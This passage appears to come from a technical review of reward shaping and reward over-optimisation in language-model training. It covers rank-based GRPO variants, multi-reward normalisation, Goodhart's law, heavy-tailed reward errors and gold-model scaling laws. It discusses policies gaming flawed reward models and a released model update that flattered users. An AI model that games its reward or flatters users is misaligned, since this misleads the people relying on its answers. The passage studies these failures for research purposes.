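QRPO clearly beat DPO with Llama on UltraFeedback and matched it with Mistral on the same data. It beat REBEL, which uses score sizes, in all four columns. But the QRPO and REBEL losses also differ in whether they train on single responses or pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranks. The ranks were also very coarse, because QRPO used one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback, so the quantile reward could take only two or four values. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of test cases passed rather than a learned score, QRPO reached 32.7% and DPO 30.2%.

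### Ranks within the group

In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) replace GRPO's normalisation with ranks. They argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the size. Their method, GPRS, scores each response by the share of its group that it matches or beats, then subtracts the group's average share. Groups A and B both get weights of 0.31, 0.06, −0.19 and −0.19.

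Near-ties therefore still count as much as clear preferences, but a single wrong score does less damage. When the third response in group A wrongly scores 100, it gets 0.375, but the true best response still gets 0.125, whereas under GRPO the true best response gets −0.54.

Zhu and colleagues used learned reward models to train two policies on summaries (TL;DR) and dialogue (HH). GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

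| Method | TL;DR, Llama3-8B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | HH, Llama3-8B | HH, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 51.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| GRPO | 52.5% | 57.6% | 55.1% | 56.0% |
| GPRS | 59.6% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 64.3% |

GPRS beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points. Its lead over REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch, was more than 8 points in two columns and less than 1 in the other two.

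They then kept the Pythia policy and varied the reward model from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Win rates changed considerably with reward-model size for GRPO and REINFORCE++, but stayed fairly steady for GPRS. In the Llama3-8B dialogue runs, GRPO and REINFORCE++ raised the scores by producing longer and more repetitive answers, while GPRS did not. These results contradict the suggestion from Fu and colleagues' runs that GRPO's normalisation prevents over-optimisation.

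The better results may not come from ranks alone. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1, while ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29. Both methods apply the KL penalty outside the advantage, so with the same coefficient, the penalty is about 3.5 times as strong relative to the advantages in GPRS as in GRPO. Unless Zhu and colleagues tuned the coefficient separately for each method, some of the stability could come from this stronger penalty. A GRPO run with all advantages multiplied by 0.29 would separate the two effects.

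GPRS averaged 47.4% and GRPO 47.0% on mathematics problems with checked answers. The small difference is unsurprising, because a right-or-wrong reward has no unreliable score sizes for ranking to remove.

### Adding several rewards

Developers often want a response to satisfy several criteria, so they add together a separate reward for each. With raw scores, a high score on one criterion can make up for a poor one on another. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% of the time on harmlessness. Each response's centred scores add up to 4.39.

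Adding the rewards is more useful after the log-sigmoid, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. If the judgements on the two criteria are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on both. That probability is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so at $\beta = 1$ training raises the probability of generating the first by a factor of 1.8 relative to the second. The reference scores serve as the weights, since a lower reference for one criterion makes its reward level off sooner, giving the other more influence.

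Wang and colleagues compared this sum with the best weighted sum of raw scores. They measured how often a response beat the starting model's median score on both criteria, according to the larger reward model. The sum of transformed scores did better with PPO and with best-of-n for n up to 191. A transformation can change the best-of-n choice here because it is applied to each score before the scores are added. The gain also appeared at low KL divergence, where over-optimisation is slight, so it probably came from the better balance between criteria. The measure favours balanced responses, which gives the sum of transformed scores an advantage.

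### Normalising each reward separately

Adding rewards before GRPO's normalisation can also make satisfying two criteria count no more than satisfying one. Suppose each group has two responses, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If one response gets neither reward and the other gets one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other gets both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the responses weights of −1 and 1 in both cases.

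*GDPO*, a method from NVIDIA (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. This gives −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation over the whole batch then keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

Centring the totals without dividing would also separate the two cases, with weights of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues object that this produces fewer distinct advantage values than GDPO in larger groups. But more distinct values are not always better, because if the developer wants to maximise the sum, two responses with the same total should get the same weight. GDPO instead gives more influence to rewards that vary little within a group. It also misses some differences between responses with the same total. Liu and colleagues say that it would distinguish three responses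 with rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but the two sets of advantages cancel exactly.

Their experiments used no learned reward models. In the first, programs scored calls to external tools for format (0 or 1) and correctness (−3 to 3). Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% average accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With GRPO without the division, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format. The wider range of the correctness reward may explain this, since centring alone lets the reward with the largest spread dominate.

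The second experiment rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On the AIME competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO, and 2.1% and 0.2% of its responses, respectively, exceeded the limit. Before this training, the model scored 55.4%, but 86% of its responses were too long. On other benchmarks the accuracy differences were smaller, and GRPO was more accurate on a few. With three rewards on programming problems, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

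Redefining a reward sometimes had more effect than changing its normalisation. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, because staying within the length limit was much easier than answering correctly. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, GDPO's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although 12.3% of responses then exceeded the limit.

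Separate normalisation has a drawback that these experiments would hardly show. Suppose a helpfulness model gives four responses group A's scores, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and a harmlessness model gives them 2.01, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.04. Adding the scores and then standardising gives 1.64, −0.01, −0.82 and −0.81, which reflects the clear difference in helpfulness. GDPO, before its batch-wide step, gives 0.82, −0.82, −0.82 and 0.82. The fourth response is tied for least helpful, but it gets the same value as the most helpful one because its harmlessness score is 0.03 higher. The effect is much weaker with rewards of 0 or 1, whose standard deviation can't be tiny in a small group unless they are all equal.

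A developer could instead divide each learned reward's centred scores by that reward's standard deviation over the whole batch. This would put the rewards on a common scale without magnifying near-ties on individual prompts. A reward that barely varied anywhere in the batch would still need a minimum divisor.

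## Why a higher score can mean a worse response

The rules for turning scores into weights favour high-scoring responses whether or not the scores are accurate. This exposes training to Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished several mechanisms behind the law. In regressional Goodhart, high scores partly reflect random error, so selecting for them improves quality less than the scores indicate. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual responses where score and quality are no longer linked, and quality can fall.

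Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what users want.

### Selection on noise

Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. The score's standard deviation is then $\sqrt 2$. The best of four normal draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the highest-scoring of four responses raises the score by an average of 1.46. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread in scores, so on average only half of that gain, 0.73, is a gain in quality. With 256 responses, the score gain is about 4.0 and the quality gain about 2.0.

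Gao and colleagues give the general rule. If $g$ is the gold reward, $e$ an independent normal error and $s = g + e$ the proxy score, then

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[g] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[s]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

The fraction is always positive, so with this kind of noise, expected quality always rises with the score, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, and they conclude that their reward models' errors must have had some other form.

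*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because one can correct for it with Bayes' rule. In the example, the developer would halve every score's distance from the mean. This corrects the estimates of quality, but the same response still comes first. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.6. The developer can't tell from the scores alone which are noisier.

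A limited amount of preference data also caps the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model training as a choice among responses with independent, normally distributed qualities, guided by $M$ comparisons. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt and the policy may move $D$ nats from the reference policy, the expected gain in quality is at most

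$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality. With $pM = 1000$, moving further than 7.6 nats can't raise this limit, which is 3.9 standard deviations. Doubling the data raises it only to 4.1. The bound explains why gains level off, but it does not by itself imply that quality falls.

### A rare flaw that scores well

Now suppose that 1% of responses have a flaw that makes the reward model score them far too high. Each flawed response has a quality of −1 and a score of 8, which is higher than almost any sound response scores. The sound responses are the same as in the previous example. Best-of-n picks a flawed response whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$.

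| n | Chance of picking a flawed response | Average score | Average quality | Average quality with noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.31 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 47% | 5.54 | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 92% | 7.69 | −0.77 | 2.00 |

The average score keeps rising as $n$ grows, but quality peaks at around $n = 15$ and then falls below its starting level. At first, flawed responses rarely appear, and choosing among sound ones brings large gains. Later, each fourfold increase in $n$ brings a smaller gain from choosing among sound responses, while the chance of picking a flawed one approaches 1.

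An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the flaw. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one flawed and one sound response, so correcting every such comparison would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Whether or Where?*. If two reward models differ only on their top-scoring fraction $\delta$ of responses, their best-of-n results differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of quality. The difference therefore stays small until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$.

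They also show that best-of-n can get worse with larger $n$ only if average quality falls somewhere as the score rises. In the example, average quality rises through the lowest-scoring 99% of responses and then drops to −1 for the top 1%. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise attributes over-optimisation mainly to errors among the highest-scoring responses. In its theoretical examples, win rates are nearly optimal once the reward model ranks the top 40% of responses correctly.

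Some ranking errors do little damage. If the reward model swaps two poor responses that both score well below the group mean, training still makes both less likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors can even help policy-gradient training and proposes accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do. These measures usually predict the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation can still be weak.

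Length may plausibly cause the kind of error in the table. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers are better throughout its training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and then overrate answers far longer than any in that data. This error would be extremal Goodhart. Even among answers of ordinary length, if informative answers happen to be longer, a policy can get a higher score by adding words without adding information, which Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. Their fourth form, adversarial Goodhart, requires an agent that deliberately games the measure, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that.

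Flattery has caused this kind of failure in a released product. In April 2025, OpenAI shipped a GPT-4o update that validated almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert, drawing on OpenAI's own account, reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards in training. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in the trial preferred the new model. No test measured flattery, though expert testers had noticed that something felt wrong.

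Such failures seem to be uncommon in best-of-n on problems with checkable answers. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks, and found that a larger $n$ made results worse in only a few cases, all in code generation. However, those pools held only 32 responses per prompt, and a flaw that occurs in 1% of responses would be absent from 72% of such pools. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, accuracy did not clearly decline for any of the reward models when they were given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and had dropped by 6 percentage points at $n = 256$.

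### Errors that depend on quality

Quality can also fall without a distinct flaw, if wrong answers have more variable scores than correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case where both sets of scores are normal. If correct answers have the higher mean ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but wrong answers the larger standard deviation ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$), small samples favour correct answers and large ones favour wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

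$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the mean scores of correct and wrong answers are one point apart and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1, $n^\star$ is about 7 when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, and about 3,000 when it is 1.25. A small change in spread therefore determines whether the problem would appear in practice. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable ones. Accuracy sometimes rose and then fell as $n$ grew.

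### Heavy-tailed errors

The size of the rarest errors matters too. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution in which that probability falls as $x^{-3}$ is heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. It only has to produce responses with enormous scores slightly more often. Suppose that errors in the score exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ under the reference policy. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.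 Raising the probability of errors above a million to 0.001% also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 to the average score in this way would require a KL divergence of 50 nats.

If quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't be much better, so the extra score is nearly all error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. It also assumes that scores are unbounded, but a model with a maximum response length has only finitely many possible responses, so its scores are bounded. For real models, the theorem therefore describes a risk that arises if a few reachable responses have enormous scores.

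The same paper also shows that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies selection by score when quality is bounded. With exponential errors, quality improves and then levels off as selection becomes stricter. With heavy-tailed power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to the average quality obtained without selection. This happens even in an example where the errors' standard deviation is 1/256 of that of quality, which puts the correlation between score and quality above 0.9999. A high correlation across all responses is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the highest-scoring ones.

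Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chat-model outputs looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a normal-looking distribution of scores does not prove that the errors are independent of quality.

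That independence probably fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues suggest that high-error responses may have features that users dislike, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even if reward models are light-tailed. In the rare-flaw example, the errors always favour bad responses, though they are never enormous.

Average quality can fall as the score rises even when errors average zero at every quality level. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact except for responses of quality between −1 and 1, which get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Responses that score 2 have an average quality of 0.87, but those that score 4 average only 0.29, because most of them are middling responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit for extreme scores as 0. It should be 1, because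 the better middling responses need smaller errors to reach the same score, but average quality does fall at moderate scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which errors have zero mean and the same variance at every quality level but heavier tails for worse responses. Stronger selection then drives average quality down without limit.

### One spurious score in a group

During training, an overrated flaw affects the policy one group of responses at a time. If the reward model overrates a flaw in group A's third response and raises its score from 1 to 10, the group's scores become 4, 2, 10 and 1, and their mean rises from 2 to 4.25. Centring then gives the best sound response, which scored 4, a weight of −0.25 instead of 2. The arithmetic is right for these scores, since a response scoring 4 would be below average if the 10 were accurate.

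Large errors of this kind can occur in practice. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which a standard Bradley–Terry reward model misranked 433 pairs, by 3.8 points on average and by up to 20. A model trained on graded preferences misranked 282 pairs, none by more than 2.5 points. Part of the difference in error size may reflect the second model's narrower scale, since the size of a point can differ between reward models.

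Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) work out the general effect in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. An error of $\Delta$ in one score shifts the mean of K scores by $\Delta/K$. The best response in group A therefore gets a negative weight once the spurious score exceeds 9, while in a group of 64 an error of 9 points would shift the mean by only 0.14. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a growing error pushes the spurious response's weight towards its limit of $\sqrt{K-1}$ and all the other weights towards $-1/\sqrt{K-1}$, so the sound responses become indistinguishable. In group A, the gap between the weights of the best and worst sound responses is 2.45 before the error, 0.86 when the spurious score is 10, and 0.07 when it is 100. Centring alone keeps that gap at its raw size of 3, but does not limit the spurious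 response's weight.

A median baseline protects the sound responses better. *MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with the median to reduce the influence of high outliers in small groups. The median of 4, 2, 10 and 1 is 3, so before any rescaling the best sound response gets a weight of 1 and the spurious one gets 7. Li and colleagues also use a robust baseline, then apply a bounded function to each score's distance from it, which limits the outlier's weight without erasing the other differences. With either method, the spurious response still gets the largest weight.

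Repeated updates make the flaw more common. When 1% of responses have the flaw, only 4% of groups of four contain a flawed response, compared with 59% when 20% have it. Suppose the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of producing the flaw, $p$ is the flaw's current frequency, and flawed responses score $g$ points more on average. With centred scores, the expected update is proportional to $p(1-p)g$. This update is 25 times as large at a frequency of 50% as at 1%, so the flaw spreads slowly at first and then quickly.

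Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up the early stage. In large groups where the scores differ only because of the flaw, the expected update becomes proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is only five times as large when $p$ is 50% as when it is 1%. The size of the overrating, $g$, cancels out, so the policy learns a slightly overrated flaw as fast as a grossly overrated one. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes a similar effect with checked answers, where a rare correct answer gets a large weight even if the policy reached it by luck.

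Once nearly every response has a flaw that the reward model favours, group-relative scores do little to remove it. If all four responses in a group have the flaw, subtracting the mean cancels the bonus they share. If three have it and score 10 while one sound response scores 4, the sound response gets a centred weight of −4.5, and training makes such responses even rarer.

### The limits of normalisation

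Changing a prompt's scores without changing their order doesn't affect which response best-of-n chooses, so it can't correct best-of-n's mistakes. In weighted training, such changes affect how quickly the policy learns each error and from which prompts, and preserving the order doesn't limit the size of this effect. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) gives an example that doesn't use a learned reward model. The main reward depends on whether an answer agrees with the majority, and a small bonus is added for another property. The bonus is too small to lift a disagreeing answer above an agreeing one. But when all the answers agree, only the bonus varies, and GRPO's division scales it up to a full-sized training signal.

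Dividing by the group's standard deviation does the same to a reward model's small errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a Bradley–Terry-style reward, so its evidence is more direct than the comparisons by Liu and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues. Removing the division improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and made the responses more varied.

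A bounded transformation, such as the sigmoid in PAR, can also change the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are flawed and score 8, and the rest score 0, as does the reference response used in the transformation. The table shows how often the optimal policy would produce the flaw.

| Reward | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 97% | nearly 100% |
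| Log-sigmoid | 2.0% | 91% |
| Sigmoid | 1.6% | 60% |

Both transformations remove nearly all of the incentive to produce the flaw when the penalty is strong, but with a weaker penalty the flaw still becomes dominant because flawed responses still have the highest reward. The limit has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues warn that applying a bounded function to the policy's average score instead would leave a heavy-tailed reward open to catastrophic Goodhart. They also point out that bounding can itself distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading program with clipped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

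Applying an increasing function to these scores can't bring the flaw's share below the 1% it had under the reference policy, because the optimal policy still shifts probability towards the response with the higher reward. Reversing that shift requires information the scores don't contain, such as new labels for the highest-scoring responses.

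## Measurements of over-optimisation

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need both the reward-model scores and the true quality of a policy's responses at many points in training. Human judgements are too expensive for this because the differences in quality are small and each estimate needs many labels, so most experiments use a second, larger model in place of people.

### The gold-model design

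Later studies of over-optimisation followed the design that Gao and colleagues used in 2022. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT, and treated its score as the true quality of a response. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO, using the gold model at this stage only to measure the result.

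For best-of-n, one pool of responses gives the whole curve. Suppose a prompt has $N$ responses, ranked by proxy score from lowest ($i=1$) to highest. If $n$ of them are drawn at random, response $i$ wins when the other $n-1$ all come from the $i-1$ below it, which has probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Averaging the gold rewards, weighted by these probabilities, gives an unbiased estimate for every $n$ up to $N$, with far less noise than repeated random draws.

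The design measures how well the proxy imitates the gold model, but it misses any errors the gold model makes in imitating people. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and one of their examples illustrates it. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring response among 10 was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The proxy's top-scoring response among 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the second response as an improvement, although "A sponge" is the usual answer to the riddle. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which applies the design to reward models that write out a verdict, likewise describes its gold model as a learned reference point and not an independent measure of writing quality.

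Lambert describes an alternative from Anthropic that does not need a larger model. Its researchers split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with both. A gap between the two scores shows that the policy has exploited errors specific to one half of the data. The comparison does not detect errors common to both halves, such as a preference for long answers.

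### Two laws for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and starting policies. The square root is a natural unit because a small change in the policy's parameters alters the expected reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to its square. In their PPO runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

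With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ the strength of the decline. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

Each formula peaks where its derivative with respect to $d$ is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning it is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

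| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

Under the best-of-n law, the gain is gone at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement-learning law, it is gone at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. (A caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

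Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to $n = 1000$, about 6 nats, and it still predicted the gold reward well when they then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning law also extrapolated from low to higher divergences, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the higher-divergence data when they chose the law. The reinforcement-learning law can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite. They tried versions with a finite slope, but these either extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

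They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose roughly in proportion to $d$ but not closely enough for reliable prediction. The coefficients of these laws therefore have to come from gold measurements, and a developer who sees only the proxy reward can't use the laws to work out where the gold reward peaks.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

With larger reward models, the decline started later and was milder. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every size, while $b$ fell as the reward model grew.

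Because $b$ appears in an exponent, a small fall in it has a large effect. In an invented example with $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. The policy can move almost three times as far in KL divergence before quality starts to fall, but the best achievable quality rises by only about a third.

More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the relationship was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, which gives a validation loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Repeating the data hardly helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The gold rewards followed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence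 that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. Only two sizes were tested, so a larger policy might still exploit the reward model faster when the difference in ability is much greater.

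### Why KL cannot compare methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Lambert puts the difference at a factor of about ten. KL divergence measures every change to the policy, including changes that don't affect quality, so this difference doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is ten times less effective.

Suppose the reference policy opens one response in 1,000 with a particular harmless phrase. A policy that always opens with that phrase, and then continues as the reference policy would, has a divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-1000 has a divergence of only 5.9 nats, even though it always picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses. Reinforcement learning probably accumulates many such incidental changes, while best-of-n changes the policy only by ranking responses sampled from the reference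 policy.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward. KL divergence still gave regular curves within one method and set-up, but even the shape of the law may differ between set-ups. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of the evidence, warns against fitting a single law across incompatible experiments.

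### DPO without a separate reward model

DPO trains directly on preference pairs, so there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality still rises and then falls. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using DPO and two related losses. With $\Delta\hat r$ as the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, the three losses are

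$$-\log\sigma(\Delta\hat r)\ \text{(DPO)}, \qquad (\Delta\hat r-1)^2\ \text{(IPO)}, \qquad \max(0,\,1-\Delta\hat r)\ \text{(SLiC)}.$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The SLiC loss stops falling at a gap of 1, and the IPO loss rises again beyond 1. Models were trained with each loss at seven values of the KL coefficient, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

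For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. It also rose and then fell within single runs. With a weak KL constraint, most runs did best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse, before they had trained on any pair twice. Memorising repeated pairs is therefore an unlikely cause. IPO was the least affected, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

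The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models at the same settings and started to decline almost at once. This can be reconciled with the findings by Gao and colleagues that policy size hardly matters but larger reward models help, because a DPO policy also defines the implicit reward, so making the policy larger enlarges the reward model too.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning law to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, had about the same error as the reinforcement-learning law. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they don't distinguish between the two laws.

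For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate, so these statistics were of little use for detecting over-optimisation. Response length was part of the problem, since it explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the smallest model than for the larger ones. Adding a length penalty changed the win-rate curve but did not remove the decline.

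The likelihood of preferred responses also turned out to be an unreliable guide. Win rates improved at first while that likelihood fell, and dropped only once it had fallen further. The reference policy had been fine-tuned on the preferred responses, so they resemble its own samples. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

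which becomes negative as soon as the policy changes at all. For summaries, unlike the mathematics and code in the tests of NCA, a moderate fall in likelihood was compatible with better results.

The parallel with reward-model training isn't exact. There is no independent proxy whose score keeps rising, and the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4. Still, the experiment shows that quality needs to be checked during training even without a reward model.

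### A law for data and KL budget

Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their theory, the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{D,\ \log M\}},$$

where $D$ is the KL budget (which they write as $K$) and $M$ is the number of preference comparisons. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

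The upper bound stated earlier, $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\log(1+2pM)\}}$, combines two separate arguments. For the budget, suppose response qualities are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality relating averages under two distributions then says that, for every $t>0$, a policy within $D$ nats of a reference policy that ignores quality can gain at most

$$\frac{D}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

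The bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2D}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. This explains why the gold reward initially grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

For the data, $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which an average of $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than find the best of these relevant ones. The best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, which is where the logarithm of $M$ comes from.

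Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this upper bound. They pick about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which uses all $M$ comparisons and ranks the responses. The policy then draws about $e^D$ of the relevant responses at random and chooses the best. When both $D$ and $p\sqrt{2M}$ are large, its gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the bound. With noisy labels, the gain grows in the same way, but the result requires more comparisons.

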